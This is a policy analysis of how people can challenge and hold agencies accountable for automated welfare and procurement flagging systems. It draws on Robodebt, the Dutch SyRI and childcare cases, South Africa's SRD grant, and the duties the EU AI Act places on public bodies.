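*Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers warned of "administrative paralysis" if staff had to replace the automated process for about 15 million applicants. The lawyers acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said that those people could appeal and have their information corrected. This defence is weak because the rules stopped people from submitting the correct information. Staff would also need to process only the disputed applications by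 hand, though there might still be many of them.

The Treasury estimated that the changes would cost up to R139 billion a year, but that figure depends on how far the government raises the grant and the income limit. Letting a rejected applicant submit proof that a job has ended would cost much less. The court had not ruled as of 25 November 2026 (Damons 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

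### What a bidder can do

Firms that compete for public contracts usually have stronger remedies, at least once the buyer makes a formal decision. For larger contracts in the EU, the buyer must tell losing bidders why they lost and then generally wait at least 10 days before signing. During this standstill period, a losing bidder can ask a court or review body to intervene. The buyer then cannot sign until the reviewer has at least decided whether to keep the contract on hold. In the United States, a firm can file a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide. A protest filed quickly enough usually stops the award or the work until the decision.

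EU law also gives firms a chance to answer one common flag, a bid that looks abnormally low. The buyer must ask the firm for an explanation before rejecting the bid. HMRC gave families no such chance before it suspended their child benefit in 2025.

Firms facing exclusion from future tenders have further safeguards. A buyer in the EU must normally exclude a firm convicted of corruption, and may exclude one if there are plausible signs that it colluded with rivals. The firm can try to prove it has reformed, which EU law calls self-cleaning. It has to pay or promise compensation, cooperate with investigators, and change its staff or controls to prevent a repeat. If the buyer is not convinced, it must explain why. The Dutch parents whom officials labelled as fraudsters had no comparable way to regain a payment plan.

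US agencies normally give a firm notice and 30 days to respond before they debar it. But they can suspend a firm immediately while they investigate, so an innocent company can lose contracts before it has a chance to respond.

These remedies are much less useful against a risk score that never leads to a formal decision. Scores in Arachne, the EU's risk-scoring tool, are confidential, so a firm may never learn that it has a high one. An official who has seen the score might ask the firm for extra paperwork. The official might also invite another firm to quote for a small job instead, and the firm that was passed over cannot protest.

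A small firm may also decide that the contract is not worth the cost of a challenge, especially if it hopes to work for the same buyer again. Bid protests will rarely expose a cartel, because firms that agreed to lose have no reason to complain.

Investigators sometimes have a good reason to delay telling a firm about a flag. Suspected cartel members, for example, may delete their messages if they find out. Investigators can secure the evidence first, but they should notify the firm before any penalty.

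### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

The Dutch state's argument for keeping SyRI secret has some merit. A dishonest claimant who knows that a system flags bank balances above €10,000 can keep €9,900 in the account and the rest in cash. The evidence that Italian officials have learned to avoid known red flags is weak, but some have probably tried.

The argument is much weaker for information about the person's own case. If the agency tells a claimant that it has a record of a job in June, the claimant can show that the job ended in May, while someone who hid the job learns nothing new. The agency might need to protect an informant or an active investigation, but neither is a reason to withhold an ordinary tax record from someone whose benefit it wants to stop.

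Agencies can also publish how often their flags are wrong, and for which groups, without revealing how to avoid being flagged. This would give a tribunal some idea of how far to trust a flag, though it would not help an individual correct a record.

The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's exact weights and cut-offs, but an agency can still show these to a court or an auditor. The Dutch state gave judges neither the model nor any other information that would let them verify its claims. The risk that people will game the system is a poor reason to withhold this information from judges, since a court can examine documents in private.

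If an agency discloses its model only to a court, the judge may not understand it without expert help, and the claimant, who knows the facts best, may not see the part that is wrong. A judge could study Robodebt's averaging formula and still not know when a particular person had worked. So a closed hearing can protect the model's weights, but the claimant still needs to see the data and a plain explanation.

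Auditors can examine an algorithm without waiting for someone to sue. In *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (2021), the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported that government algorithms were not a black box to it as an independent auditor. It recommended that the government explain its algorithms to citizens and tell them where to take their questions. The report is good evidence that outsiders can inspect such tools without the tools being made public. But the auditors relied on ministries to report which algorithms they used, and tested only three in detail, so they could have missed a harmful one.

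They also warned that many algorithms came from outside suppliers, who sometimes kept the data and inner workings secret. A government can avoid this by including a right of inspection in the contract when it buys the software. This right is much harder to negotiate once a court has asked for the information.

### Why individual appeals miss systematic faults

A tribunal hearing an appeal usually decides whether one decision was right. Suppose a programming mistake creates 10,000 false debts and 2% of the people affected appeal. If those 200 appeals go to 50 tribunal members, each will see about four, mixed in with many unrelated cases. Only the agency sees all 200, and it can cancel those debts one by one without looking for the cause, leaving the other 9,800 people with false debts.

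The lack of an appeal is also poor evidence that a decision was correct. Michigan later reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them. Some people may never have received the letter, while others may have assumed the computer was right or not known how to prove it wrong. Wrong decisions are more likely to go unchallenged when the agency makes people disprove a debt, as Robodebt did.

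Some faults are not visible in a single case file. A claimant may suspect that a model flags migrants disproportionately, but cannot prove it without knowing whom else it flagged. Ng (2025), in *Robogovt*, compares legal challenges in Australia, Britain and the United States and finds that discrimination claims against the data or code have not been fruitful, while claims that the results were irrational or violated due process have succeeded in all three countries. One likely reason is that a person can often show that a calculation is absurd using only their own payslips.

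Appeals can even strengthen a bad rule, as Dutch parents' defeats in court did until 2019.

Organisations brought the SyRI, BOSCO and South African cases, probably because they can collect complaints from many people, pay for experts and challenge the system itself instead of one result. In the SyRI case, the court declared the two individuals' claims inadmissible but ruled in favour of several of the organisations. If a country lets only the flagged person sue, its courts will hear few such cases about secret flags.

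An agency can do much of this work without a lawsuit. When an appeal succeeds, the agency can record why and search for other cases with the same fault. Automation makes the search easier, since the software that created 10,000 false debts can usually list them. The agency could then stop collecting those debts and write to everyone on the list, whether or not they had appealed.

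## Who answers for the system?

Several organisations usually share responsibility for a flagging system, so each can blame another when it goes wrong. Dutch municipalities, for example, decide who gets welfare, but a separate body, the Inlichtingenbureau, sends them signals about payments that may be wrong, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). Suppose a municipality stops someone's welfare because of a signal based on an out-of-date record. The municipality can blame the signal, the Inlichtingenbureau can say it only passed on the data, and whoever keeps the record can say the mistake was harmless until someone used it to stop a payment.

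Accountability is easier if everyone knows beforehand who has to explain which part.

| Who | What they should answer for | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Whether the policy is lawful and what a flag may lead to | The Robodebt proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| Operational manager | Thresholds, staffing, checks, and when to stop | HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process |
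| Data supplier | Errors and known limits in the records | The Home Office match covered five years of travel instead of one |
| Vendor | Whether the software works as agreed and outsiders can inspect it | Some Dutch suppliers kept their algorithms' inner workings secret |

A supplier that gives a clear warning passes on some of the responsibility. The Home Office had warned HMRC about the limits of its travel data, so HMRC had to answer for suspending payments first. Ministers can't be expected to read code, but they can ask whether the law allows a calculation and what happens to people who don't reply.

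An agency that depends on others for its software may be unable to answer for it. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) found that Dutch customs relies heavily on the tax agency to maintain and renew its IT systems, but knows too little about the risks in those systems. The finance minister is responsible for both agencies, so parliament at least knows whom to question. When the supplier is a private company, the agency can explain only the parts of the system that its contract lets it inspect.

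### Who can stop a system?

Outside bodies differ a great deal in what they can do about a faulty system. The table describes the usual powers in the EU, though the details vary between countries.

| Body | What it can do | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Inspect the system and report to the agency's managers | No |
| National audit office | Inspect the system, publish the results and check again later | No |
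| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints and recommend remedies | No |
| Press | Publish evidence | No |
| Data protection authority | Fine the agency, order changes or ban a use of personal data | Yes |
| Courts | Overturn decisions or strike down the rules behind them | Yes, if someone sues |
| Parliament | Question ministers, hold inquiries, and change laws and budgets | Yes, if there is a majority |

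Auditors and ombudsmen can only report their findings, but they often know the most about a system. Auditors can examine a system that nobody has complained about, and an ombudsman may be the first to see that many people have the same complaint. But both depend on honest answers from the agency, which Australia's Ombudsman did not get about Robodebt.

A data protection authority has much stronger powers, since few welfare models could run without personal data. But it may use them too late. The Dutch authority fined the finance ministry over the childcare risk model and the FSV blacklist only after both were out of use. The fines also moved money from one part of the state to another, so they probably deterred officials less than the publicity did.

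Parliament can remove a minister, but that may not change how an agency works. After the Dutch government resigned over the childcare scandal in January 2021, the same four parties formed the next government under the same prime minister, Mark Rutte.

The people running a system often switch it off themselves. Amsterdam's head of social affairs ended the Smart Check pilot, and Dutch benefits managers shut down the childcare model. The people in charge can act faster than any outsider, but they may be reluctant to admit that their own system is harming people. A court had to end SyRI because the Dutch state was still defending it.

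### Dutch supervision after the scandal

The Netherlands has had more reason than most countries to improve its supervision. In 2022 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, tested nine algorithms the government was using, including ones that supported decisions about rent benefit, state pensions, traffic fines and medical fitness to drive. The auditors examined governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT security and ethics.

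Three algorithms met the requirements and six did not fully meet them. The auditors highlighted three weaknesses:

- Some agencies had not agreed with their suppliers what the algorithm should do or how to check that it did it.
- Some had no proper rules on who could use the data.
- Some did not check for bias.

The first weakness is especially serious for accountability because an agency that never specified how an algorithm should work has no standard to hold the supplier to.

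The auditors chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are faulty. The three that passed show that an agency can meet the requirements.

Some of the problems remained four years later. On 11 November 2026, the data protection authority reported that the tax agency had failed on 10 of the 12 points the authority checked (Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026)). The agency did too little against discrimination and had too few systems for recording who looked at which personal data.

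It also could not show that its staff meaningfully intervened in decisions involving algorithms. In June, the Dutch government had concluded from agencies' own accounts that staff always did. The agency cannot expect others to rely on its reviews if it keeps no evidence of them, though the regulator's finding does not prove that tax officials approve every flag without thinking.

The 12 points vary in seriousness. One complaint was that the agency put citizens' identification numbers in payment references, which could let someone who knew a person's number find out about a tax debt. That is a privacy problem, but much less serious than a biased fraud model.

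The same day, the newspaper Trouw reported, in a headline carried in Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026), that the tax agency had so far reviewed only 3 of 100 algorithms. Many of the other 97 may be harmless, but the agency does not yet know which. It would do well to start with those that affect payments or select people for checks.

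### An algorithm meant to help parents

Toeslagen, which is now separate from the tax agency, has used an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") since 2022. It flags parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that staff can help them report changes in income or household before the debt grows. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them flagged by the algorithm.

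This is a much better use of a flag than stopping a payment, because a parent flagged by mistake gets an offer they can refuse. But in May 2025 the audit office reported serious flaws. Advisers kept notes of their conversations with parents, and colleagues who investigate misuse could read those notes. The auditors warned that a mother might tell her adviser that her partner had moved in, expecting help with the form, and then face a fraud investigation, though they did not find that this had happened.

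On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* summarised a Volkskrant report that Toeslagen was still using the algorithm despite its serious flaws. The algorithm was also missing from the public register, so parents could not look up how it worked.

The audit office could describe these problems but could not order Toeslagen to fix them. It has some influence, because the Dutch parliament cannot discharge ministers of responsibility for a year's spending until the auditors have approved the national accounts. But that approval covers the state's finances as a whole, so parliament is unlikely to delay the discharge over one algorithm.

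Switching the algorithm off may not be the best answer either, since parents could lose help that keeps them out of debt. Toeslagen could instead register the algorithm and stop fraud investigators from reading the advisers' notes. If the agency cannot keep advice separate from fraud investigation, parents would be right not to trust the offer of help.

### Australia since the Royal Commission

Australia has taken action against some of the individuals behind Robodebt. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could punish only those who still worked in the public service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, but its findings were not criminal convictions.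 The Royal Commission criticised several ministers by name but had no power to punish them.

Punishing individuals may make officials more careful about misleading colleagues, but the next agency cannot learn from it what to check before automating a decision. In July 2023 the Royal Commission therefore recommended a legal framework for automated decisions.

Three years later, the government promised to develop one. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates the announcement to 20 July 2026. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* puts the attorney-general in charge of a framework "to better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies, but gives no deadline and does not say whether there will be a new law. Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, pointed out that the promise renewed an old commitment.

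Australian government policy already requires agencies to name an official who is accountable for their use of AI and to publish a statement about that use. The Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) transparency statement* names its chief information officer as that official. A head of IT can answer for whether software works, but is the wrong person to decide whether benefits law allows income averaging. The policy might not have covered Robodebt, since it applies only to AI.

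On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that covers automated decisions more broadly. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a decision, explain the result to the people affected, and let staff override high-risk systems. The bill would generally bar agencies from automating decisions that call for judgement. It would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit systems.

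These rules could have helped with Robodebt, particularly if the risk assessment had covered what happened when someone's earnings varied. But Robodebt was already unlawful, and officials misled the Ombudsman about it. Audits would therefore work better if the Ombudsman could take documents and data directly from an agency's systems instead of relying on the agency's account.

The bill is unlikely to pass without government support. OPAX lists five other bills that Chaney has sponsored, and parliament has removed four of them from its agenda.

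Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues that the problem continues elsewhere. For most of a year, she says, an algorithm had the final say on older people's care funding and staff could not override it. The government changed this only after many complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and staff can still correct only "clearly incorrect" results. Chaney is a politician promoting a bill, but her account describes a clear design failure, because no one can properly answer for a result that cannot be changed.

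Chaney also says that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. People who answer an MP's survey on the subject are probably more worried than average, so the figure is weak evidence about Australians in general.

### Penalties that came back

Australia's targeted compliance framework, much of which is automated, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to look for work. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the authorities had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. A 2022 change to the law had given officials discretion over whether to cancel, but the automated process did not allow for this discretion.

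The government began suspending the most severe penalties in 2024. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, October 2026) reported that some would resume the following week. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving staff guidance and training. Welfare advocates objected that the department had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

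The advocates are right that a department which has cancelled payments unlawfully should publish evidence that the new process works before it restarts penalties. It could run the corrected software on old cases, have independent lawyers check a random sample of the results, and report how many were wrong. Training staff will not help if the software still acts before they have considered the case.

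### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess whether a person is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains.

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that only flag claims. The European Commission's guidance page *Essential Services* gives the example of AI that looks for signs of fraud in benefit applications and passes suspicious ones to a caseworker. The Commission considers this high-risk because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. An agency may therefore have to meet the Act's requirements even if it can argue that a flag is not an automated decision under the GDPR. The Act exempts fraud detection from its rules on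 credit scoring, but not from those on benefits.

The Act also divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. The provider has to manage risks, test the system, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A public agency that deploys the system has to:

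- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it
- register its use in an EU database
- assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it
- keep its logs for at least six months
- tell people that it is helping to make decisions about them
- suspend it and alert the authorities if it seems to pose a serious risk

An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties. People affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

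These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out.

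Systems already in use may have even longer to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amended Act keeps a grace period for them. As originally passed, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make such systems comply. An agency could therefore run an old fraud model for years before it has to meet these rules, although the GDPR already applies.

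One change in the amended law will help sooner by letting agencies that use AI, as well as the companies that develop it, process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This may give the Dutch tax agency a more lasting basis for bias tests than its temporary permission, at least for tools that count as AI.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. This excludes Robodebt's averaging and probably many systems that decide benefits claims today. Of the nine algorithms the Dutch auditors tested, four made some decisions automatically, and all four were technically simple. The two complex ones, which checked passport photos and predicted crime, only supported staff. A law that covers only complex systems can therefore miss the ones that affect people most directly.

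Most procurement tools also fall outside the high-risk category, because public procurement is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission also says that the rules on benefits do not cover AI that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement. A tool that flags a tender with one bidder would not normally be high-risk, but it could become so if police used it to profile individual officials or company owners in a criminal investigation.

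This difference is reasonable as long as a procurement flag only leads someone to read a file. But if a government used a risk score to exclude small firms automatically, a wrong flag could take away people's livelihoods, much as it can in welfare. An excluded firm would then have to rely on procurement law.

National authorities will be able to order agencies to correct or withdraw high-risk systems that break the rules. Each country can decide whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, but an order to stop using a system is likely to matter more to an agency than a fine paid with public money.

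### Do registers and impact assessments work?

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems that agencies use, which helps outsiders ask questions about them. An impact assessment sets out whom a system could harm and how to prevent that harm. It is supposed to happen while the agency can still change or abandon its plans, so it can prevent a bad system from starting. Registers and assessments both usually depend on what the agency chooses to disclose.

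British departments have been slow to fill their register, although the government made its use mandatory in 2024. In a December 2024 debate on a bill to make impact assessments compulsory, a minister said that departments had completed some records and would publish them within weeks (Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*). By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many systems should have been registered.

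An entry can also be misleading. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check still lists advantages that the live pilot did not support, so someone would need to check even a complete register against test results.

Impact assessments have a mixed record too. Dutch benefits managers adopted the required privacy assessment for the childcare model in March 2021, eight months after permanently shutting the model down. Before expanding its child benefit checks, HMRC predicted only a small burden on eligible families. Amsterdam took its assessment much more seriously, but Smart Check still failed in live use after several reviewers had approved it. The city also consulted a council that included welfare recipients, who gave the most useful warning but could not enforce it.

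Assessments are more useful if they contain predictions that someone can later check. An agency could state how many people it expects to flag wrongly, how long their payments will stop, and at what error rate it will switch the system off. If the agency predicted 500 wrongful suspensions and caused 14,000, the responsible manager would have to explain why the system was still running.

Auditors can test whether a register is complete by compiling their own list of systems from an agency's software contracts, IT budgets and data-sharing agreements. If they found 50 systems that affect people's payments and only 20 were registered, the compliance rate would be 40%. The AI Act will add a stronger incentive to register, because it will bar public authorities from using a high-risk system that its provider was required to register but did not.
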